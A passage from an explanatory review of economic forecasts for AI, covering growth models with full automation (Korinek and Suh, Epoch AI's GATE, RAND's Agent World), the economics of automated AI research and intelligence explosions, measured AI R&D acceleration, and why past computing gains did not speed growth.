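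*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects most strongly that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out research. If AI helped scientists make discoveries faster, those discoveries would raise productivity across the economy, including in work that AI cannot do. The essay suggests that even a moderate shift of research towards computing could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, so they say others may see their estimate as a lower bound.

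The critics are right that task accounting can't predict which abilities AI will have in ten years. It estimates the value of a given set of abilities, so a low result is not evidence against explosive growth. But the critics need their own estimate of how much AI will speed up research, which is harder to measure than the saving on a customer service call.

### Shenk's three assumptions and their tests

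Shenk's *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, May 2026) traces the gap between forecasts to three assumptions and proposes evidence that could test each. The forecasts range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. The quadrillion-dollar figure in the title comes partly from applying a forecast of world growth to the US economy, so it is more an illustration than an estimate.

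Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is a total for ten years, but Shenk also compares it with an annual figure, the 18 percent GDP growth in a scenario by Korinek, and calls the difference 25-fold. Marginal Revolution had warned about this confusion. When both figures are annual, the difference is about 250-fold, though Acemoglu's figure is for TFP and Korinek's is for GDP.

Shenk's first assumption is about whether some tasks will remain too hard for AI or will just take it longer to learn. The proposed test is to look at wages. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep their earning power, AI is automating only easy tasks. If wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, AI is also automating hard ones. The result may not be clear for years, because copywriters' pay would fall before nurses' pay even if AI eventually learns every task.

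The second assumption is how quickly institutions adapt. Shenk contrasts the OECD's lower forecast, which emphasises regulation, licensing and liability, with Goldman Sachs's, which assumes investors will fund whatever earns a return. To test this, Shenk would watch whether AI use spreads from technology and finance into regulated, labour-intensive industries such as health care. This is the most useful of the three tests for a ten-year forecast, because surveys already track adoption by industry and the result would directly change what the forecast assumes about adoption.

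Acemoglu's formula leaves out the third assumption, about whether AI can automate innovation. Signs that it can would include more patents per dollar of research spending, a shorter time from the start of a project to its first patent, and more success in clinical trials. For Shenk, the decisive sign would be research output that grows with computing power instead of with the number of researchers.

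In May 2026 Shenk judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics. In most US industries, fewer than 10 percent of firms used AI, wage gaps were not narrowing, and scientific productivity showed no clear rise. The finding on scientific productivity is the weakest evidence of the three about what AI can do now, because patents and drug approvals appear years after the research behind them.

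## How fast could output grow if machines did almost all work?

The ten-year estimates stay small largely because their inputs limit how much work AI can do. Other models let machines take over nearly all tasks. Output can then grow as fast as people can build more machines, so the growth rate depends on how much an economy invests and how quickly the machines pay for themselves. Published models of this kind give growth rates from about 5 percent to well over 20 percent a year.

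### Growth when capital replaces labour

In the textbook growth model, which Robert Solow introduced in 1956, firms combine capital with labour. If the capital share is 40 percent and the number of workers stays the same, doubling the capital stock raises output by 32 percent. Doubling it again raises output by another 32 percent, but takes twice as many new machines. Because machines also wear out, all investment eventually goes into replacing old ones, and growth stops unless technology improves.

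If machines can do every task, twice as many machines produce twice as much, because there is no shortage of workers to run them. Output is then proportional to capital, and the growth rate follows from three numbers:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

3 percent = 20 percent × 0.4 − 5 percent

In this example, people save and invest 20 percent of output. Capital is worth 2.5 years of output, so each dollar of it produces 40 cents a year, and 5 percent of it wears out annually. Investment therefore adds 8 percent to capital each year, and after wear, capital and output grow by 3 percent, no faster than the world economy grows today. This growth would continue even without new technology or more people, which is impossible while production needs labour.

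Faster growth requires capital that pays for itself sooner. The table keeps depreciation at 5 percent.

| Time for capital to produce its own cost | Growth if people save 20% | Growth if people save 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 3% | 11% |
| 2 years | 5% | 15% |
| 1 year | 15% | 35% |
| 6 months | 35% | 75% |

These payback times apply to the whole capital stock, including buildings and roads. A chip that earns back its price in a year does not bring 15 percent growth if it also needs a factory that takes much longer to pay for itself. Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings. If all capital lost 30 percent of its value a year, an economy that saved 20 percent of its output and had a one-year payback time would shrink by 10 percent a year.

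Growth therefore depends heavily on the price of a machine that can do a person's whole job. Suppose that in the first example's economy, each such machine costs as much as one worker produces in a year, and ordinary capital still accounts for 40 percent of costs. Each dollar of capital, including the machine workers, then produces about 35 cents a year, and growth is 2 percent. If the machine workers cost a tenth as much, each dollar produces $1.41 and growth rises to 23 percent.

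### Korinek and Suh's path to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how an economy could move from today's mix of human and machine work to full automation. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers takes almost none, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. In their model, computing power grows exponentially, and the maximum computation a task can require and still be done by machines grows with it.

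The outcome depends on how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty. If difficulty has no upper limit, some work always remains for people, but if the finite capacity of the human brain sets a limit, machines eventually pass it and can do every task.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | grows about 2% a year |
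| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | reaches steady growth of 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | reaches the same 18% sooner |
| Bout of automation | many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | grows more slowly once labour is scarce again, from about year 9 |

The 5 and 20 years are the ends of the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023 for when AGI would arrive.

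In this model, with Korinek and Suh's starting values, output would rise by only about 31 percent if machines suddenly became able to do every task, because the economy would still have the same number of machines. Once machines could do 82 percent of tasks, there would be too few of them for further automation to raise output until people built more.

The rapid growth comes from building those machines. Korinek and Suh assume that, under full automation, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents a year and 10 percent of capital wears out. The formula then gives:

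18 percent = 56 percent × 0.5 − 10 percent

In the model, households save 56 percent of output because they plan far ahead and capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. The world now saves only about 27 percent. At that rate, the same machines would give growth of 3.5 percent a year, and at a saving rate of 20 percent the economy would not grow at all. People would probably save more if capital earned 40 percent a year, especially since its owners would receive nearly all income. But doubling the world's saving rate is a strong assumption, and it accounts for most of the 18 percent growth.

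The machines' output matters as much. If each dollar of capital produced 30 cents instead of 50, the model would give 8 percent growth, even with households saving 60 percent of their income. Korinek and Suh describe their values as standard, but no existing economy shows what capital would produce if it did all the work.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, the key difference between them is how difficulty is distributed across tasks. That distribution determines when fast growth begins and whether it lasts, but it does not affect the 18 percent figure, which is the same whether full automation takes five years or twenty.

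Output could also grow 18 percent a year without full automation. In the version where some tasks always need people, long-run growth is twice the yearly rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks, as long as investment keeps up. Automating 1 percent of those tasks a year gives the familiar 2 percent growth, and automating 9 percent gives 18. To sustain 18 percent growth, machines would have to keep taking over 9 percent of the remaining tasks every year, even as those tasks got harder.

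Korinek and Suh also add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to their model, and growth eventually stops. In a separate version, machines automate research as well as other work, and growth keeps accelerating. They did not combine the two, so their model doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

### How GATE turns investment into growth

Korinek and Suh take the pace of automation as given, whereas in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) it depends on investment. GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) simulates the world economy using three modules that form a loop.

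The first module turns investment into effective compute. Money can go into chips, research on better chips or research on better software. Better chip designs help only new purchases, while better software also makes existing chips more useful. Research has diminishing returns. With the default settings, doubling spending on chip research speeds up progress by only about 10 percent. Buying chips in a hurry also raises the cost per unit of computing power. About 30 percent of the hardware is lost to wear and obsolescence each year.

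The second module turns effective compute into automated tasks. Training compute widens the range of tasks AI can do. Beyond a starting threshold, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks. For instance, if full automation took 10,000 times as much compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase would automate a quarter of the tasks not yet automated at the threshold. Longer computation on each task can partly make up for less training. In one of Epoch AI's examples, 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect as ten times as much training. The compute not used for training runs "digital workers", whose number equals the available compute divided by the compute the task requires.

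The third module turns tasks into output. Digital workers and people both work on the automated tasks, and people alone do the rest. Ordinary capital receives 35 percent of income. A single imaginary planner then decides how much output to consume and how much to invest in AI and other capital, to make households as well off as possible over many decades. This investment goes back into the first module.

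With the default settings, the loop runs extremely fast:

- The best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output.
- World output grows by 23 percent in 2027.
- Growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks.
- Growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho, who report these results, were surprised that growth rose so much before full automation. A simplified calculation with GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6 shows why. Suppose AI takes over 30 percent of tasks, with practically unlimited digital workers to do them, and all human workers move to the remaining 70 percent. The economy can then do about 2.5 times as much work. If ordinary capital grows by the same factor, so does output. If this happens over five years, output grows by about 20 percent a year, even though people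 still do most kinds of work. If it takes thirty years, output grows by only 3 percent a year. GATE's high growth rates therefore depend on how quickly AI automates tasks as well as how many.

The model's predictions for compute are less precise. According to Epoch AI's announcement, the world would have enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even under cautious assumptions about research. The announcement also predicts that growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent, or 6 to 60 percent a year. These predictions assume that any task can be automated with enough compute.

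### Can the world invest $25 trillion in AI?

The default path was already far from reality in its first year. At the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an H100 chip, $25 trillion would buy more than 600 million of them, about 30 times the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of the $25 trillion would go to research, but factories could not have supplied even a small part of those chips in a year. Actual AI investment is only now approaching $1 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho themselves call the 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

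They explain the $25 trillion by how much full automation would be worth. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all that work, reaching full automation even a year sooner could justify enormous spending. The imaginary planner also knows that full automation will work and counts every benefit to society, while a real company has to allow for failure, competitors and future taxes.

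Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the model more realistic. In the version that Potlogea and Ho report:

- investors underestimate the returns to AI research by a factor of ten
- investors see a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks
- people whose tasks are automated never move to other work

With all three additions, world output grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and explosive growth arrives only around full automation. The first two additions reduce initial AI investment from 24 to 15 percent of world output. That is still more than $16 trillion, so these obstacles explain only part of the gap between the model and actual investment. Potlogea and Ho say they do not know what explains the rest. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as much a reason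 to doubt GATE's near-term growth figures, which depend on the modeled investment taking place.

Epoch AI asked the economist Ben Golub and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to review the model extensively, and consulted other economists, including Korinek. Much of the criticism concerns simplifications that make growth too easy. The model uses a single fixed number for how well human and AI work complement each other, although this will probably change as AI improves. In the model, digital workers can do physical jobs without robots, and new technology spreads without delay. The model also uses a planner in place of real markets, where powerful companies might limit supply to keep prices high.

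Epoch AI accepts most of these points. It says human and AI work are likely to interact in more complex ways than its model allows, and that modelling physical tasks separately would be highly speculative without good data. It chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies will compete, and hopes to add markets later.

Other critics consider GATE too cautious. It leaves out technological progress outside AI, and in the model AI cannot rapidly improve its own software unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates. Epoch AI agrees that leaving out non-AI progress may make GATE's growth estimates too low, but including it would often produce growth without limit, which the model cannot handle.

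Potlogea and Ho argue that criticism from both sides supports a middle position, in which neither explosive growth nor its absence is nearly certain. But errors in opposite directions may not cancel out, and a shortage of robots could delay growth for years before better technology had any effect. Epoch AI is more careful in its guide to GATE, where it recommends the model for studying general patterns, calls the numerical predictions much less reliable, and says they are not its own forecasts.

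### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, gives much lower growth, although it assumes more capable AI. It compares two extreme futures for an advanced economy. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive, mainly in research. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace people completely in all work, including research, and each is at least as productive as a person. Sytsma ran both scenarios 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, with a different combination of assumptions each time.

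| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

The growth gap between the two worlds averages 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. The mean is higher because a few simulations have extremely fast growth. Those simulations also raise the study's headline result, that Agent World's economy is 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. At the two median growth rates, it would be about 1.7 times as large. In about 2 percent of simulations, Agent World ends up slightly smaller because it has too few agents and they are not productive enough.

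Agent World grows more slowly than GATE mainly because it has fewer digital workers. Its spending on computing equipment is between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP, compared with 24 percent for AI investment in GATE's first year. The price of computing in Agent World also falls by only 15 percent a year, about half the recent rate.

Sytsma also assumes that one unit of compute supports between 0.00001 and 0.01 full-time AI workers, and bases the unit on roughly what one H100 can calculate in a day. If a unit means that much capacity every day, each AI worker needs between 100 and 100,000 H100s. By contrast, Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, though only for tasks that the models could already do. In Sytsma's analysis, the number of AI workers per unit of compute affects the growth gap more than any other assumption, followed by the share of GDP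 spent on compute.

Averaging over twenty years lowers the figure further, because agents are scarce at first. In simulations where agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, Agent World grows at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045. Where they make up less than a quarter, the difference is small. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may bring only a fraction of the benefits, but this does not follow directly from the comparison, because the economies with mostly AI researchers are also the ones where agents are cheap and plentiful.

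The averages are weak evidence of which outcome is likely, because they depend on ranges for agents' productivity and compute needs that Sytsma calls "highly speculative". Sytsma also assumes that AI is safe and that the transition causes no disruption, which makes the growth estimates more optimistic.

### Why the models disagree

In all three models, machines can replace people, but the models differ in how many machines people build and how much each one produces. The rates below are for total output, and growth per person is almost as high.

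| | Korinek and Suh | GATE, default settings | Sytsma, Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | everything after 5 or 20 years | more tasks as compute grows | everything from the start |
| Investment | 56% of output in the long run | 24% of output on AI alone in 2025 | 20–30% of output in general capital, 0.3–10% in compute |
| Growth per year | 18% after full automation | 23% in 2027 | 5.8% on average, 2025–2045 |

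*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes the wide range of growth forecasts largely to disagreement about AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists do not. That explains much of the gap between these models and the ten-year estimates. But in Agent World, AI workers match people from the first year, yet growth averages less than a third of Korinek and Suh's 18 percent. Someone certain that AGI will arrive soon could reasonably expect growth of 5 percent or 20 percent, depending on what AI workers cost and how much people invest in them.

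If the world kept saving 27 percent of its output and 5 percent of capital wore out each year, the simple formula implies that explosive growth of 30 percent a year would require the capital stock to produce enough output to cover its own cost about every nine months. By Epoch AI's estimates, that now takes about four years. If all capital wore out as fast as computer chips, the capital stock would have to cover its cost in less than six months.

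## Could automated research make growth keep accelerating?

In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy grows by a steady 18 percent a year under full automation. Growth could keep speeding up if machines also did the research that improves machines, depending on how quickly good ideas run out.

### How research turns into ideas

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the yearly improvement in technology to the number of researchers and to the technology that already exists. The standard version comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

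*Ȧ* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* is the level of technology, *Ȧ* is how much it improves in a year, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant that reflects how productive each one is. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. The exponent *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

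Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *δ* × *L*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. This rate falls as technology improves, so a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Steady growth needs ever more research input, the central result of semi-endogenous growth theory.

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in fields from farming to computer chips. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

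The return to research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a return of about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but chips improved much more relative to the increase in research effort.

### When better software supplies the researchers

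AI could restore the loop that falling birth rates broke, because a company can buy research labour in the form of compute, and better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Ord shows this by replacing *L* with *C* × *A*, where *C* is compute and *A* is now the efficiency of AI software:

*Ȧ* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Software progress then accelerates, even with no new chips, if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* is above 1. A 1 percent improvement in software adds 1 percent to the research workforce, and that extra effort has to improve software by more than another 1 percent.

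Suppose *λ* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.6, so *r* is 1.5. Suppose also that the first doubling of software efficiency takes eight months, which is close to the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues report. With a fixed research workforce, each doubling would take about 50 percent longer than the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, and the next one takes 19 percent less time. The doublings take 8 months, then 6.5, then 5.3, then 4.3. An infinite series of these intervals adds up to about three and a half years, so the equation gives infinite efficiency at that point.

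If the two values were swapped, each doubling would take 23 percent longer than the last and growth would fade. The speed also depends on the size of the exponents, since halving both leaves *r* at 1.5 but delays the infinite point to nearly seven years.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined these possibilities with one equation, in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on the capability it already has. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise the result in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Growth decays towards zero if returns are decreasing, and capability becomes infinite in finite time if returns are increasing. Exactly constant returns give exponential growth.

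Like Roodman, Ord takes infinity as a sign that the model eventually stops applying, so the practical question is how far AI would get before then. Ord also shows that accelerating growth need not lead to infinity, even mathematically. If *Ȧ* equals *A* × log *A*, growth keeps accelerating but *A* always stays finite, and the number of digits in *A* doubles at regular intervals. Efficiency might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, with each step taking the same time.

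Infinite growth also requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, but nobody knows how far they can improve it this way.

### How much automation is enough?

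The number of AI workers an economy can run depends on more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models three connected loops. AI improves its own software, designs better chips, and raises output, which pays for more chips and research. If the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, growth becomes what the paper calls "explosive", meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

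Their best-known result is that growth would become self-reinforcing once AI did 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, including research. At 8 percent, the steady growth rate would double.

A simplified version of the condition, with rounded values, shows why the threshold is so low. The first column of figures gives the percentage by which AI labour eventually rises if AI does all the tasks in a sector and AI labour initially rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if the total, weighted by the share of tasks AI does, exceeds 1.

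| Sector | AI does every task | AI does 13.3% of tasks everywhere | AI does all software research, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.0 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5.0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Producing goods and services | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Total | 7.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The values for software and chips are their returns to research, because progress in either means the same money can run more AI workers. Other research has a return of 0.3, but it also raises output, which attracts investment and brings its total effect to about 0.5. The value for production is 1 because output eventually rises in line with labour once firms have added machines, and higher output pays for more chips.

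Chip research accounts for two-thirds of the total. Automating a task there has five times the effect of automating one in ordinary production (the plain-language summary gives about ten times). The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether chips keep improving as readily as they have for half a century. If the return to chip research were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 13 to 20 percent. The return to software research matters much less, since raising it from 1 to 1.9 lowers the threshold only from 13 to 12 percent.

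The last column corresponds to the paper's most dramatic simulation, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output reaches infinity within six years. In an economy that had just passed the 13 percent threshold, the same process could take many decades, so the economy might look quite ordinary for a long time.

All these figures assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so no task that people still do can cap output. With weak links, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before and the acceleration fades, as in simulations by Jones and Tonetti. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This is reasonable, but it means that passing 13 percent once is no longer enough. The result then depends on how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks, which the model does not predict.

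In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic model, automation passes 13 percent, but faster research adds little to growth because discoveries in that model do not improve AI.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself after AI research is automated: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The odds are lowest for software, the fastest loop, and rise as the loops get slower. Developers can use improved software almost immediately, but better chips have to be manufactured first.

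### Is the return to AI research above one?

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. It measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On past trends, each additional point on the index takes about 15 percent more effective compute. If *r* is 1, developers can get that increase from software alone with 15 percent more research effort. In that case, the loop sustains itself if each additional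 point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Faster engineers also do not speed up every part of research. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models contribute.

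Their threshold depends on the assumption that *r* is 1. They get that value by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort, both of which they put at threefold a year. If *r* were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent per point, and the reported gain of 9 percent would exceed it. If the engineers were really only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold for every value of *r* in the range.

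The inputs to *r* are poorly known. Estimates of software progress across all stages of training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, *r* would be 2.1. Research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is rising that quickly without a matching increase in progress, *r* is lower than it appears.

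AI companies could settle much of this with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for three things:

- how fast software efficiency is improving inside the companies
- how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI agents
- what share of technical advances comes from AI

They found no public data on spending on AI agents. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

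### Compute, duplication and slow experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. Experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Even a million AI researchers would then have to share the same limited supply of chips. Developers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale.

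Software progress may also depend on growth in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues in which efficiency in the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements seem to help only when developers have enough compute to use them. If so, better algorithms would go unused until more chips arrived, and the software loop could not run faster than the hardware loop for long.

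The measured returns, *r*, already reflect duplication, because they come from years when AI companies were hiring fast and some new staff must have repeated each other's work. But headcount only doubled or tripled each year, whereas Chan and colleagues think one developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI matches them at today's running costs. Past data are a weak guide to the effects of so large a jump. Copies of one model might also have the same blind spots and pursue the same ideas, which would worsen duplication, although they could share results more quickly than people do.

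AI is likely to speed up some parts of its own development much more than others. If a training process has two stages that each use half the compute, eliminating the compute for one stage only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect this uneven progress to produce growth spurts, in which AI advances quickly until the less improved stage uses most of the compute. If they are right, a few months of acceleration would be poor evidence of an explosion.

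### How much AI research has AI taken over?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November report, measures the company's use of coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

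Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rates do not measure what share of all research AI could do. The September instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that by mid-August agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. Yet very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

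AI's judgement about research is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

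The best outside evidence on how automated research affects AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

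METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

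Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, and that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such extrapolations rest on benchmarks, which imply that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as those it reliably completes inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as inside Google.

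Naam's comparison is a good reason not to convert benchmark scores directly into research output, but it does not show that research has stalled, since OpenAI's own success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. METR's result does not prove Cotra right, because AI can double the pace of progress while developers keep adding chips and staff, yet be too weak to sustain the acceleration without those additions. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the next few measurements will be unusually informative.

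### Faster AI progress is not the same as faster GDP growth

The software loop requires AI to be good at AI research, but GDP depends on everything else people pay for. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise output, and show that narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. They think this is more likely in the near term because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. However, a narrow system might discover how to learn from much less data, which would quickly make it useful in other fields.

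The production side of Davidson and colleagues' model can be used to estimate how much more abundant AI labour would raise output. If AI does 5 percent of the tasks in ordinary production, labour receives 60 percent of income, and a burst of software progress makes AI labour a thousand times as abundant, output rises by about 23 percent at first, and by 41 percent once firms have added other machines to match. If AI did 13 percent of the tasks, the immediate gain would be about 71 percent. These gains would be very large for an economy but far smaller than the thousandfold improvement in AI, and weak links, which the calculation leaves out, would reduce them.

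Discoveries outside AI could add to this, but many of them depend on physical tests. If a drug takes three years to design and seven to test, instant design cuts the total from ten years to seven. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than any person might not greatly accelerate technology in general, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time. Simulations could replace some tests, and AI could run many trials at once, but researchers would still need five years to test whether a treatment works after five years.

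AI progress can also accelerate before the wider economy does. Cunningham and colleagues note that the economic loop can run through a single company, whose better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Once the size of the economy limits spending on compute, further acceleration depends on AI doing more of the work outside AI companies.

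## Why did vastly more computing power not speed up growth before?

A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet US output per person has kept growing by about 2 percent a year. Conversable Economist quotes Jones as saying that people have 100 million times the computing power of the early 1970s on their desks but "are not 100 million times more productive". In a 2024 book quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, even Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known forecaster of runaway technological progress, calls the slowdown in productivity growth since the 1990s "one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade". Anyone who expects rapid growth in computing power to speed up economic growth has to explain why fifty years of similar progress did not do so.

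### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

The usual answer is that computers improved enormously at some tasks and hardly at all at others. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because one rubber seal, an O-ring, failed, although nearly everything else on board worked. In 1993 Kremer named a theory of economic development after the seal. In that theory, a product is worth little if any essential step goes wrong, so doing the other steps better does not help much. In research, Jones notes, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

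Weak links also take up a growing share of spending. This is known as Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, but the musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the idea to AI and conclude that "what is essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

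The share of US business income that goes to the owners of computing equipment fits this account. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers are now everywhere. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 and the price of computing halves, people buy only about 23 percent more of it, so their spending on it falls by 38 percent.

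The fall in the income share is weaker evidence about the size of the elasticity. If the elasticity were 0.3 and the uses of computers had stayed the same, a tenfold drop in the price of computing would have cut the share from 4.3 percent to about 0.9 percent. The share fell much less than that. Either people kept finding new uses for computers, as they clearly did in the late 1990s, or the elasticity is closer to one.

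The income figures come from a December 2024 government release, so they miss most of the AI building boom. The closest newer figure is in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which found in July that information-processing equipment had returned to its early-2000s share of the value of all business equipment. That figure measures what companies own, so it can rise before the new equipment generates any income.

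### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

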